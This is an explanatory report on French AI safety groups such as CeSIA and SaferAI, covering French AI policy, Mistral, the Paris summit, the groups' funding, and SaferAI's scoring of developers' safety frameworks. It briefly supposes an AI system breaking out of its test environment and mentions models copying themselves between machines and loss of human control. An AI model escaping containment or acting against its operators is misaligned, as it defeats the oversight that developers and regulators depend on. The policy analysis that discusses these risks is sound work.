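# French AI safety organisations, the government's support for Mistral, and the 2025 Paris AI summit

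## France's AI policy and the groups that work on AI safety

A few French non-profit organisations work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The two main ones are the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) and SaferAI. The French government has large ambitions in AI. It courts investors, backs the Paris company Mistral AI as a European rival to the American developers, and hosted the intergovernmental AI Action Summit in February 2025. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron gathered states and companies in support of the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. It is hard to establish whether the French groups changed any of these decisions, partly because most of the evidence comes from the groups themselves.

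### Terms

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The harm can come from misuse (such as using a model to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon), from accidents, or from loss of human control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The signatories of the Paris Call promised evaluations of similar risks. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's account of the meeting, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the evaluations will mainly cover loss of control and malicious uses in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons.

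A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, so a French company can use it without depending on a foreign supplier. But malicious users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. CeSIA has said that France's enthusiasm for open-source AI worries it for this reason, and for the more speculative reason that future systems might copy themselves from machine to machine.

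Mistral is France's national champion in AI, meaning a company that the government supports because it wants a domestic competitor in a strategic industry. This is awkward for safety groups because any duty on developers of powerful models would also apply to Mistral.

The French words *sécurité* and *sûreté* do not correspond consistently to the English "safety" and "security". CeSIA, explaining its own name, translates "safety" as *sécurité* and "security" as *sûreté*. The usage is the same in French civil aviation, where *sécurité* concerns accidents and *sûreté* concerns hijackers. In the nuclear industry, though, *sûreté nucléaire* means the prevention of accidents. Writers on AI use both conventions. The think tank Institut Montaigne called the British, American and Singaporean AI safety institutes "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA" in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, while the French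 Foreign Ministry used "sécurité et sûreté" together in a memo on France's position. The Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) also mixes them. Its title has *sécurité* alone where the English title has "safety and security", and its first sentence has "sûre, sécurisée" where the English has "safe, secure".

To a French civil servant, *sécurité* also means cybersecurity and national defence, so an official can fully support "la sécurité de l'IA" while thinking about hackers. In November 2026 the government described how it would spend 200 million euros of public money on AI and cybersecurity. Alliancy's *Menace cyber "grave et inédite"* reported that the money will pay for AI that detects attacks, simulates them and helps respond to them. This spending is sensible, but it does little to stop a developer from losing control of a model.

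Some French researchers distrust the subject of AI safety altogether. In *Promesses artificielles ou régulation réelle*, a study for the foreign-policy institute Ifri, De Roucy-Rochegonde (2025) wrote that the technology giants draw attention to long-term and sometimes far-fetched threats, including human extinction, to distract from nearer problems such as intellectual property and tax. She quoted the philosopher Émile Torres, who holds that talk of the apocalypse is more captivating than talk of Kenyan workers paid $1.32 an hour to moderate content for AI systems. This criticism of corporate motives is plausible, but it does not settle whether the threats are real, and it applies poorly to a small association that wants binding rules on those same companies. French safety groups should still expect to hear it, and CeSIA has adapted. Its staff generally present failures that researchers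 have already demonstrated rather than theoretical arguments.

### What the government wants, and who decides

French AI policy has mostly been about capacity and adoption. On 9 February 2025, the eve of the Paris summit, Macron announced 109 billion euros of AI investment in France. Swissinfo's *Macron pede "reação" europeia na cúpula sobre IA de Paris* reported that the money was to come from the United Arab Emirates, American and Canadian funds, and French companies. The figure therefore measures investors' promises and is a poor guide to public spending. Macron also promised to speed up permits for data centres, using the rebuilding of Notre-Dame as a model.

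France's AI policy has also consistently sought sovereignty. The minister for AI told a Senate committee on 4 November 2026 that France was following a "third way", independent of American and Chinese models, and she wanted public purchasing to favour European suppliers, according to Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026). A month later she said at the economy ministry that adopting AI was "not an option but a necessity". Companies have been slower to act than ministers. Of the 5,000 subsidised AI assessments that the government announced for businesses in July 2025, only 70 had begun a year later, according to Alliancy's *Le gouvernement relance son plan IA pour les PME* (2026).

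France had strong reservations during the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, but by November 2026 Macron was speaking of "the beginning of a regulation of frontier AI", in an interview that Journal du Net summarised in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He named dangers to children, democratic security and national security. Loss of control could fall under national security, though he did not single it out.

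Four offices share most of the responsibility.

- The Élysée is the president's office; it convenes the international meetings and published the Paris Call.
- The minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff in late 2026 and Clara Chappaz at the time of the Paris summit, speaks for the government on AI in parliament and promotes its use.
- The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) is the part of the economy ministry that looks after business and industrial policy.
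- The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works under the prime minister and coordinates the ministries on security matters.

The DGE and the SGDSN jointly lead INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which Chappaz announced on 31 January 2025, as the news site Indiplomacy reported. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) described its mission as bringing together existing bodies. Its four members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science research institute Inria, the digital-regulation expertise centre PEReN, and the national metrology and testing laboratory LNE. INESIA has no legal personality, as an official explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, so it cannot hire people or sign contracts in its own name. Its members provide the expertise.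 LNE (2025), for example, claimed to have carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over fifteen years, many of them on language processing, image processing and robotics.

A safety group that wants something from the French state therefore has to deal with an office whose job is to help companies grow, another whose job is to protect the country, and a president who can overrule both.

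### Mistral, CeSIA and SaferAI

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. The company released its first model, Mistral 7B, with open weights that September. It has since published the weights of many other models, but sells some of its more capable ones only as a service. It also offers businesses and the public a chat assistant, launched as Le Chat in 2024. Mensch took part in Macron's meeting of 9 November 2026, and Mistral signed the Paris Call.

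CeSIA was founded in March 2024. When it introduced itself before the Paris summit, it described its mission as "fostering a culture of AI safety" and said it had eight employees, three freelancers and numerous volunteers. They teach university courses, advise on policy, do technical research and help YouTubers and journalists explain AI risks.

SaferAI is a smaller and more specialised non-profit, best known for rating how well AI developers manage risk. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists its founder, Siméon Campos, as executive director and Henry Papadatos as managing director. Campos was also an adviser to CeSIA when it introduced itself, so praise from either group is weak evidence of the other's influence.

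### From the AI Act to the Paris Call

- **2023:** France voices its reservations in the EU negotiations on the AI Act; negotiators reach a political agreement in December.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The British government hosts the first summit of the series, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **21–22 May 2024:** At the second summit, in Seoul, leading developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
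- **August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties to follow in stages.
- **31 January 2025:** Chappaz announces INESIA.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France and India co-chair the Paris summit; the US and UK refuse to sign its declaration, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported.
- **September 2025:** Campaigners launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks for international prohibitions on unacceptable AI risks, during the UN General Assembly.
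- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, where Macron speaks on the 19th, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026).
- **17 June 2026:** At the G7 summit in Évian, Macron asks for stronger international regulation, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026).
- **21 September 2026:** Leaders from more than twenty countries call for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI; France does not sign, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported.
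- **9 November 2026:** Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call, by the count of Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

The summits' names show a change of emphasis, from safety at Bletchley to action in Paris and impact in Delhi. De Roucy-Rochegonde thought the French choice of "action" reflected the tension between risk and opportunity that makes AI so hard to regulate internationally. The last two entries seem inconsistent. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with helping to lay the groundwork. This is probably the September appeal, which France had declined to sign seven weeks earlier.

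### Four levels of influence

A group that lobbies a government can obtain four different things: access, citation, adopted text and changed conduct. These are easy to confuse, especially for the group itself. A hypothetical association of five people in Lyon might propose only that companies be required to tell ANSSI within 72 hours if they lose control of a model during testing.

Access means that officials listen. For example, an adviser to a minister might give an association forty minutes, ask good questions and keep a copy of its note. An entry in the adviser's diary would prove only that the meeting took place. The adviser may have met a dozen other organisations that week, some of which asked for the opposite.

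Citation means that a document names the group. Half a year later the ministry publishes a report on AI incidents, and a footnote cites the association's note. This is better evidence than a meeting because anyone can check it. But the report might cite the note for a statistic and then recommend voluntary reporting with no deadline.

A group's text is adopted when its wording enters a rule. If the government issued a decree with a 72-hour deadline, the association would want to claim credit, perhaps rightly. But European data-protection law already sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, and an official could have taken the number from there without reading the association's note. Crediting the association would require either successive drafts showing that the deadline was added after it intervened, or confirmation from the person who added it.

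Changed conduct means that a state or a company acts differently, and it is the purpose of the other three levels. For example, a developer's system might break out of its test environment, and the developer might report this to ANSSI within three days, as the decree requires. The decree has worked if the developer used to keep such incidents quiet. If it was already reporting them voluntarily, the association has won a rule without changing what the developer does. A group can also skip levels, since a company may read the note, think it sensible and start reporting without a decree.

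Most of the evidence about the French groups shows that they had access to policymakers or were cited, rather than that they changed policy. CeSIA's founding announcement listed round tables with Mistral, the OECD, ANSSI and other public bodies, and reported that the final report of the summit's expert consultation cited its contribution eleven times. CeSIA also said it was contributing to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but this shows only access unless someone can identify a sentence it contributed that was adopted. The announcement also thanked funders and invited collaborators, so CeSIA had little reason to mention meetings that led nowhere. This doesn't make its claims false, but they describe its activity rather than its effect on policy. Despite the eleven citations, the summit closed with a declaration on "sustainable and inclusive" AI.

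CeSIA may well have helped bring about INESIA, France's national AI evaluation body, but its account shows only that it had access to one of the organisations involved. CeSIA wrote that it was advising the government on such a body and had close links with LNE, which it expected to set the body up. Within months the government announced INESIA, with LNE as one of four members and the DGE and the SGDSN leading it. Institut Montaigne had made similar recommendations in April 2023, before CeSIA existed, and had later complained that France was falling behind Britain, the United States and Singapore. The official in the Inria interview said that Inria had been working on the subject with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for more than a year. Establishing more about CeSIA's role would require drafts or testimony from the DGE or the SGDSN.

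## Setting up, funding and staffing a safety organisation in France

CeSIA and SaferAI both grew out of EffiSciences, a non-profit founded in January 2022 to point French students and researchers towards problems its founders considered urgent: AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, described EffiSciences as a university student group when it recommended a first grant of $9,600. A grant of $205,000 followed in 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *EffiSciences Existential Risk Programs 2023* (2023). By June 2023, EffiSciences had four employees and about twenty volunteers.

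### How one association became several

Siméon Campos, a co-founder of EffiSciences, started SaferAI in 2023. He had already spent a year at a start-up working on large language models, according to Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which advises a few wealthy donors on grants, listed $325,800 that year for a "Campos Safer AI Project". This was almost certainly SaferAI's initial funding, and it came from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, who also gave EffiSciences $10,000.

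SaferAI works on technical standards and methods for estimating risk, and it rates AI developers, leaving teaching to other organisations. It recruited people from neighbouring fields for this work. Its head of research had been a manager at the consultancy Gartner, its head of standards an aviation engineer, and its head of policy had spent five years at the OECD. Campos drew no salary for a time and lived on other grants, according to SaferAI's funding page on Manifund, a website where AI safety projects raise money. He seems to have stepped back since. His OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, describes him as founder and board member, while *Henry Papadatos*, on the same site, lists Papadatos as managing director.

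The AI staff of EffiSciences created CeSIA in 2024. CeSIA dates this to March in its announcement and to May in its appeal on Manifund. The difference may be trivial, since the centre still used EffiSciences as its legal structure and had not yet registered separately. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had run the AI unit, became executive director. Florent Berthet, the executive director of EffiSciences, became head of operations.

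The bootcamps also became a separate organisation, ML4Good, under Nia Gardner. EffiSciences continued to work on biology. Manifund's *Biosecurity bootcamp by EffiSciences* describes a yearly seminar at the École normale supérieure (ENS) and a five-day course led by two virologists.

Two other French groups are Pause IA, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI systems, and the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on public policy for general-purpose AI. The lab also employs former ML4Good participants, so it recruits from the same small pool of people as CeSIA.

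### Courses, bootcamps and a textbook

EffiSciences began with teaching because its members thought most of France's best students had never heard the case for worrying about advanced AI. They tried several formats, and *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, June 2023) reports the results, including the poor ones.

| Activity in the first year | Students | What they did next | Cost, where given |
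|---|---|---|---|
| Two ML4Good bootcamps | 36 | 16 highly involved in AI safety | about €900 a head |
| Turing Seminar, three courses | 40 | 5 wanted further training, 2 were to teach the course | – |
| Two hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved | about €12,000 in all |
| Introductory talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact | – |
| Three one-day courses | 45 | – | €100 for food |
| Four self-study groups | 20 | groups soon stopped meeting | – |

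On these figures, the bootcamps cost about €2,000 for each person who became highly involved, and the hackathons about €4,000. The organisers concluded that they had spent too much on the hackathons. The comparison somewhat overstates the bootcamps' advantage, because a student who gives up ten days for a course is probably already keen and might have found the field without it.

The unit tried to correct for this by estimating how much extra full-time work people would do on AI safety in the following months because of its activities. It estimated that the two bootcamps would add the equivalent of 7.4 full-time workers and that all its activities together would add 23, spread over 43 people. That total seems to include the unit's own founders and volunteers. Its definition of "highly engaged" was also generous, and included people who wrote blog posts as well as people who took research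 internships. The unit reported all these numbers itself, in a post that also asked readers for money.

The original ML4Good camp put two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees in a country lodge for ten days. For the first days, the trainees programmed for about seven hours a day. They learned the basics of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, then built from scratch a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. After that they learned some reinforcement learning (training by reward) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). In the evenings they discussed the safety literature, and they finished with small projects. The organisers deliberately kept the camp shorter than the course that had inspired it. They thought participants could learn more technique later, and that the camp's main value was showing people they could do useful work within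 two years.

Former participants and partner groups soon ran the camp in Switzerland and Germany. CeSIA credits a camp in Brazil in July 2024 with starting or reviving four groups in Latin America. Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time employees, told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar that the organisation was running twelve camps that year. A typical camp attracted 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places. The staff had added a 15-minute interview because applicants could now use a language model to write a convincing statement of motivation. They had also shortened some camps to eight days. ML4Good was preparing a course on AI governance, with about 40 per cent of the content taken from the technical course. It was looking for working professionals as well as students, partly because professionals are easier to place in jobs.

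The average camp cost about €30,000, or €1,500 a participant. Teachers, assistants and a cook were the largest expense. The early camps appear to have cost less, at roughly €16,000 each in 2023, although Oliveira guessed that they had cost more because nobody had yet set up the routines.

In his CV, Segerie claimed by early 2026 more than 20 replications, a 98 per cent recommendation rate, and "hundreds" of professionals who had moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. The recommendation rate is believable. One participant in the 2025 French camp, commenting on *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, wrote that they left with a step-by-step plan for contributing to the field. But a high recommendation rate doesn't show that participants changed career. Twenty camps of 20 people would have had 400 participants. At the success rate of the first two camps, about 180 of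 them would have become highly involved, on the generous definition. "Hundreds" of career changes would therefore require more camps, a higher success rate, or a large contribution from CeSIA's other courses.

Segerie says the alumni's employers include Mistral, the GPAI Policy Lab, Yoshua Bengio's safety laboratory LawZero, and the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. He does not say how many people went to each or what they do there. A former trainee at Mistral might be testing its models for dangerous capabilities or making them faster. A camp in France also does not necessarily add to the French workforce. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May*, for example, was written by an Indian project manager who lives in Germany.

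The Turing Seminar is more firmly rooted in France. It began as ten two-hour sessions on what current AI systems can do, how they might cause serious harm, and how researchers study their inner workings. Students can take it for credit at ENS Ulm and at ENS Paris-Saclay, where it is part of the MVA, a master's programme that trains many of France's future AI researchers. CeSIA called it the only accredited course of its kind in France and suggested, with a question mark, that it was the first in continental Europe. Segerie later called it the first in the EU.

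The seminar disappointed its teachers as a recruiting tool. Many of the best students wanted an internship in France and could find none related to AI safety. Dana and colleagues still considered the course worthwhile because it gave them credibility with the universities. This is a reasonable defence, though it means the course could teach students about a field in which France had almost no jobs. EffiSciences planned to offer internships itself and hoped to open a research laboratory in Paris.

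The course material grew into the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook that Segerie wrote with Markov Grey and others. Most of the money came from Ryan Kidd, who distributes grants through Manifund. Segerie reports more than 1,000 student users worldwide, but doesn't say whether they worked through the book or only opened a chapter. A free textbook is probably the cheapest thing these groups make, since each additional reader costs them almost nothing.

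### Where the money can come from

Foreign philanthropy has paid for most of this. CeSIA's announcement listed five main funders, without giving amounts: the German charity Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the London-based Longview Philanthropy, an unnamed Swedish foundation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of the grants were unrestricted, so CeSIA could spend them on rent or salaries as well as on particular projects, which is a great advantage for a new organisation. Such donors also already understand the subject, so a group can say openly that it is concerned about loss of control.

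The drawback is that there are so few funders. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) lists a grant of £114,504 to ML4Good in January 2025. Good Ventures, which funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists a further £709,496 over two years, or about £355,000 a year. Twelve camps at Oliveira's average price would cost €360,000, so a single donor could be paying for nearly all of them. Open Philanthropy also recommended £82,300 for two camps run by a British offshoot.

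SaferAI's grant from Tallinn in 2025 depended on even fewer people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks panels of evaluators to estimate how much good each extra sum would do at each applicant, and an algorithm combines their estimates. The algorithm tends to favour an applicant that one evaluator strongly supports over one that everybody finds acceptable. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $311,000 for SaferAI, of which $307,000 came from a three-person panel and none from the six-person main panel. This doesn't necessarily mean the main panel disliked SaferAI, since the algorithm accounts for what others have already given. But if two or three evaluators had thought differently, SaferAI might have received very little.

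Of that sum, $111,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced these pledges partly to make its recipients less dependent on it. CeSIA is not on the published list for 2025, although it had named the fund as a supporter a few months earlier. The list is incomplete, so CeSIA may still have received money. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round, again with written guidance from Tallinn on priorities.

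A French official has more reason to worry about the shared outlook of CeSIA's foreign funders than about their nationality. Under a government that talks so much about sovereignty, an official might reasonably ask why foreign donors are paying for advice on French policy, but the funders are spread over several countries and have no obvious national interest in common. Several of them belong to, or are close to, effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and Berthet co-founded its French branch. The funders and the people they pay agree about the importance of AI risk. This does not make the work wrong, but it gives an official good reason to look for a second opinion.

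The obvious reply is to disclose funding, but the groups have done so only in part. CeSIA names its main funders but doesn't give amounts. SaferAI told Manifund's donors that it could not publish a detailed list, though it might give more details in private. This is awkward because SaferAI's best-known product is a public rating of other organisations. CFG, a Brussels think tank that shares a funder with CeSIA, names its donors in *Our funding* and refers readers to an annual financial overview.

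EU funding is harder for people in Paris to criticise as foreign. Erasmus+, the European Commission's education programme, has paid for some ML4Good camps. Such grants make a small association more respectable, but they are tied to a project and suit training much better than lobbying. Segerie has also been an evaluator for the EU AI Office since 2026, working in a consortium with three other organisations on the risk that AI systems manipulate people. The role is unusually stable because it runs until 2028. It also creates a conflict of interest that CeSIA will have to manage, because the group lobbied over the Code of Practice and its director now helps the regulator apply it.

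European foundations are another possible source of funding. The European AI & Society Fund supported 60 organisations in 2025 with money from 17 partners, according to its *Annual report 2025*. More than half of those organisations were social and environmental justice groups, so a French association worried about loss of control over AI would be competing for money from a fund that mainly supports other kinds of groups.

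French public money would best answer doubts about foreign influence, but CeSIA's list of main funders includes no French public body. One obstacle is that INESIA, the natural partner, cannot sign contracts, so a group would have to approach one of INESIA's members or a ministry. The larger problem is independence, because a group that wants strict duties for Mistral would be asking a state that promotes Mistral to pay its salaries. Public bodies can help in less compromising ways, as the two ENS do by hosting the seminar and giving academic credit for it.

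Selling advice would bring in money without donors, and a client's willingness to pay is some evidence that the work is useful. CeSIA might be able to sell some of its technical work, such as BELLS, its test of the filters meant to catch dangerous requests to language models. In its appeal, it described building tools with organisations that might use them to apply the AI Act. But the customers with the most money are AI developers, and SaferAI, which grades these companies, would have a conflict of interest if it also took their money. A group might reduce this conflict by capping income from developers at, say, a tenth of its revenue and publishing its client list.

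### CeSIA's first budget

The appeal on Manifund shows what a small French safety organisation cost in 2024. CeSIA wanted to operate for twelve months on the following budget:

- $212,000 for salaries, covering the equivalent of six full-time posts
- $74,000 for programmes, of which $50,000 was for research grants and internships and $24,000 for talks, round tables and workshops
- $52,000 for offices, travel, equipment, computing and other general expenses

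CeSIA needed $338,000 in total. It had already raised $150,000, which paid for the heads of research and policy and half of the executive director's post, and it still needed $188,000. The internship money was a small response to the shortage that had frustrated the Turing Seminar's students.

Salaries at CeSIA averaged about $35,000 a post, which is very little for people who could work at an AI company. Even so, losing a single $100,000 grant would leave CeSIA unable to fund almost three of its six posts. Because it depends on a few donors, this could happen if one evaluator in another country changed her mind.

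Small donations could help after such a setback, but CeSIA had not made it easy to give. Nathan Metzger complained on the appeal page that he had been unable to donate, and that the project had a high minimum, a short deadline and little visibility. Berthet sent him to the EffiSciences donation page and promised to pass the money on to CeSIA if he recognised Metzger's name.

CeSIA nonetheless grew quickly, to eight employees and three freelancers by late 2024. In early 2026 Segerie described a seven-person team. The two counts may not cover the same people, so they are weak evidence that the team had shrunk, but it had evidently stopped growing. In May 2026 CeSIA advertised three posts, which would bring the team to ten if it filled them all and nobody left.

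SaferAI had more ambitious plans, and its leaders told Manifund that they could use more than €2 million. With the next $300,000 they would hire machine-learning researchers and a pool of research assistants, give part-time senior staff more hours and start paying Campos. Outside evaluators were more cautious. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimated that SaferAI would receive another $70,000 if the whole round had $5 million more to give, and $240,000 if it had $15 million more. Both estimates can be sincere, because the fund was dividing a limited sum among dozens of applicants while SaferAI's leaders were listing everything they would like to do.

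### Too many tasks and too few experienced people

In the comments on the same appeal, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked why such a small, new organisation was attempting advocacy, research and training at once. Berthet agreed that this was a risk but said the activities helped one another. He said the courses produced volunteers, of whom CeSIA had more than fifteen, and the technical work gave public institutions a reason to talk to it. Trying several things would also help CeSIA learn which ones to drop, he said. CeSIA repeated in its announcement that it might narrow its focus.

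It did so to some extent. ML4Good took over the camps, and by early 2026 Segerie was describing CeSIA's work as three political tracks: French policy, the application of the AI Act, and an international campaign for red lines. In its May 2026 advertisement, CeSIA said its one goal for the next 18 months was to help replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. Berthet's defence therefore holds up fairly well, although CeSIA has not published the comparison of activities that he said the experiment would provide.

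SaferAI heard a similar criticism from one of its funders. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher who makes grants through Manifund, praised its reputation and its contacts among policymakers. He also warned that rapid growth under inexperienced leaders would strain its management, and that its work on standards, ratings and policy advice needed coordinating. SaferAI's team told him it would explore a narrower approach over the next six months. Gleave still gave it most of his remaining budget. Longterm Wiki's *General support for SaferAI* puts the grant at $100,000.

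Hiring experienced people is harder than dropping projects. CeSIA wrote in its appeal that it struggled to find policy staff who both understood the subject and knew the right people in government. London has more safety organisations and Brussels has the regulator, so good candidates have reasons to leave Paris. Training makes this worse in one respect, because ML4Good succeeds even when its graduates join the EU AI Office instead of CeSIA.

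People also move to France from safety organisations abroad. Variengien, who co-founded CeSIA, had worked at the non-profit Redwood Research in Berkeley and the company Conjecture in London, both AI safety organisations. He came to Paris in December 2023 to help start a research centre. CeSIA's appeal listed him as head of research, but by the time of its announcement, CeSIA listed him as an outside collaborator.

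CeSIA responded in 2026 by no longer requiring applicants to work in Paris or speak French. Its three posts could be done remotely from anywhere in the EU or the United Kingdom. This makes many more people available for European and international work, but it helps less with the policy problem CeSIA described in 2024, since someone in London who doesn't speak French will find it hard to get to know French ministry staff.

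## Rating developers and testing models, outside the state and inside it

SaferAI is too small to make a developer hand over an unreleased model and lacks the money to test all the released ones, but it can read what developers publish about themselves. Several of the largest developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company intends to find and control catastrophic risks from its models. SaferAI rates these documents. When the first ratings came out in October 2024, Siméon Campos said they would fill a gap until governments assessed developers themselves (Chow, 2024, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, TIME). Four months later, the French government announced INESIA.

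### How SaferAI marks a framework

The first edition gave six companies a mark out of five for how they looked for flaws in their models, anticipated threats and reduced risk. Anthropic came first with 2.2, rated "moderate". TIME reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and that xAI scored zero.

The first edition of SaferAI's ratings drew on anything a company had made public. Later editions use only the companies' safety frameworks, partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once, and partly because large companies publish more and would gain from volume alone. The list of criteria has also grown, and the July 2025 edition had 65, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives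 the fullest account and scores the twelve developers that had published a framework.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers whether the company considers the known dangers, searches for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and whether it turns this into thresholds it can measure.
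- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, how precisely the company specifies them in advance, and how it checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, who audits, and what outsiders learn.

For each criterion, a researcher gives a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A mark of 0 means the framework does not mention the matter, and 50 means it covers the matter in a structured way but leaves important gaps. A company that "may consider" a measure gets a lower mark than one that promises it. One researcher marked the first three dimensions and a second marked governance, then two others checked all the marks for consistency. The researchers gave 780 marks in total, covering 65 criteria for each of 12 companies. SaferAI published its reasons for each mark, with quotations from the framework and advice on how to improve it.

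| Developer | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
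| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These marks are low partly because SaferAI took its standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. Such a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. This figure is probably the most useful one for officials, because developers often object that stricter rules would be impossible to meet, yet at least one developer has already made each of these commitments in writing.

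The scores are especially low on the risks that most worry French safety groups. The median score for safeguards against loss of control is 6 per cent. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on searching for risks that nobody has yet listed, and none scored more than 10 per cent.

### From the criteria to Meta's score

Meta's framework is comparatively good on one subject, risk modelling, and weak on most others. Its score for risk identification comes from three parts.

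| Part | Meta's marks | Result | Weight in the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 25% for coverage and 10% for justifying what it leaves out, with equal weight | 17.5% | 40% |
| Unknown risks | 0% for internal searches and 0% for outside ones | 0% | 20% |
| Risk modelling | 50% for publishing risk models (weight 40%), 38.75% for its method (40%), 25% for outside validation (20%) | 40.5% | 40% |

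The mark for method is itself a weighted average of three scores. Meta received 50 per cent for having a defined method (70 per cent of the weight), 0 per cent for feeding the results of open-ended tests back into its risk models (15 per cent), and 25 per cent for concentrating on the most severe and likely scenarios (15 per cent).

The dimension score is 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 40.5 = 23.2, which SaferAI rounds to 23. Meta's other three scores are 27, 20 and 15. The average of the four is 21.25, so Meta's overall score is 21 per cent.

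Neighbouring companies in this ranking have very similar scores. If the researcher had given Meta 25 per cent instead of 50 for publishing risk models, Meta would have lost four points on risk identification and one point overall, which is its whole lead over Google DeepMind. The order also depends on the weights, which are SaferAI's own judgement. If risk treatment counted for 40 per cent and the other dimensions for 20 per cent each, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by about 22 to 21. An official can safely rely on the gap between Anthropic and Cohere, but not on the exact order in the middle.

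SaferAI publishes its calculations, so anyone can check them. The section on loss of control contains a small mistake. The printed weights for its three criteria are 40, 40 and 20 per cent, but the printed scores are correct only if the first weight is 30, which makes the total 90. Correcting this would change no company's overall score by more than about a tenth of a point. The errors in the reference list are more embarrassing. For example, Stelling and colleagues cite a study of sexual activity and contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian schoolchildren as part of their support for the claim that companies respond to public assessment. These errors barely affect the scores, but an official who wanted to use the paper against a developer's lawyers would want a corrected version first.

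### What a good mark is worth

SaferAI rates the promises a company makes in its framework, but its method cannot establish whether the company keeps them. xAI, for example, had committed to publishing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A careful company with a short framework would score lower than a careless one with a well-written framework. SaferAI also checks whether a procedure exists but not whether it is any good, so a developer can earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if it has set the threshold far too high.

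G42, an Abu Dhabi company that few people would consider a leading developer, came third. It promises yearly external audits and has a management committee for AI risk, which no other company in the ranking fully matches. Perhaps the leading developers should copy it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that smaller developers may find it easier to promise strict controls because their models are unlikely to trigger them, and this may apply to G42. Another explanation is that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as it discloses in a footnote. This is good evidence that G42 found SaferAI's expertise useful, but it is also a good reason for a different organisation to rate G42.

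Other raters reach different results because they measure different things. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

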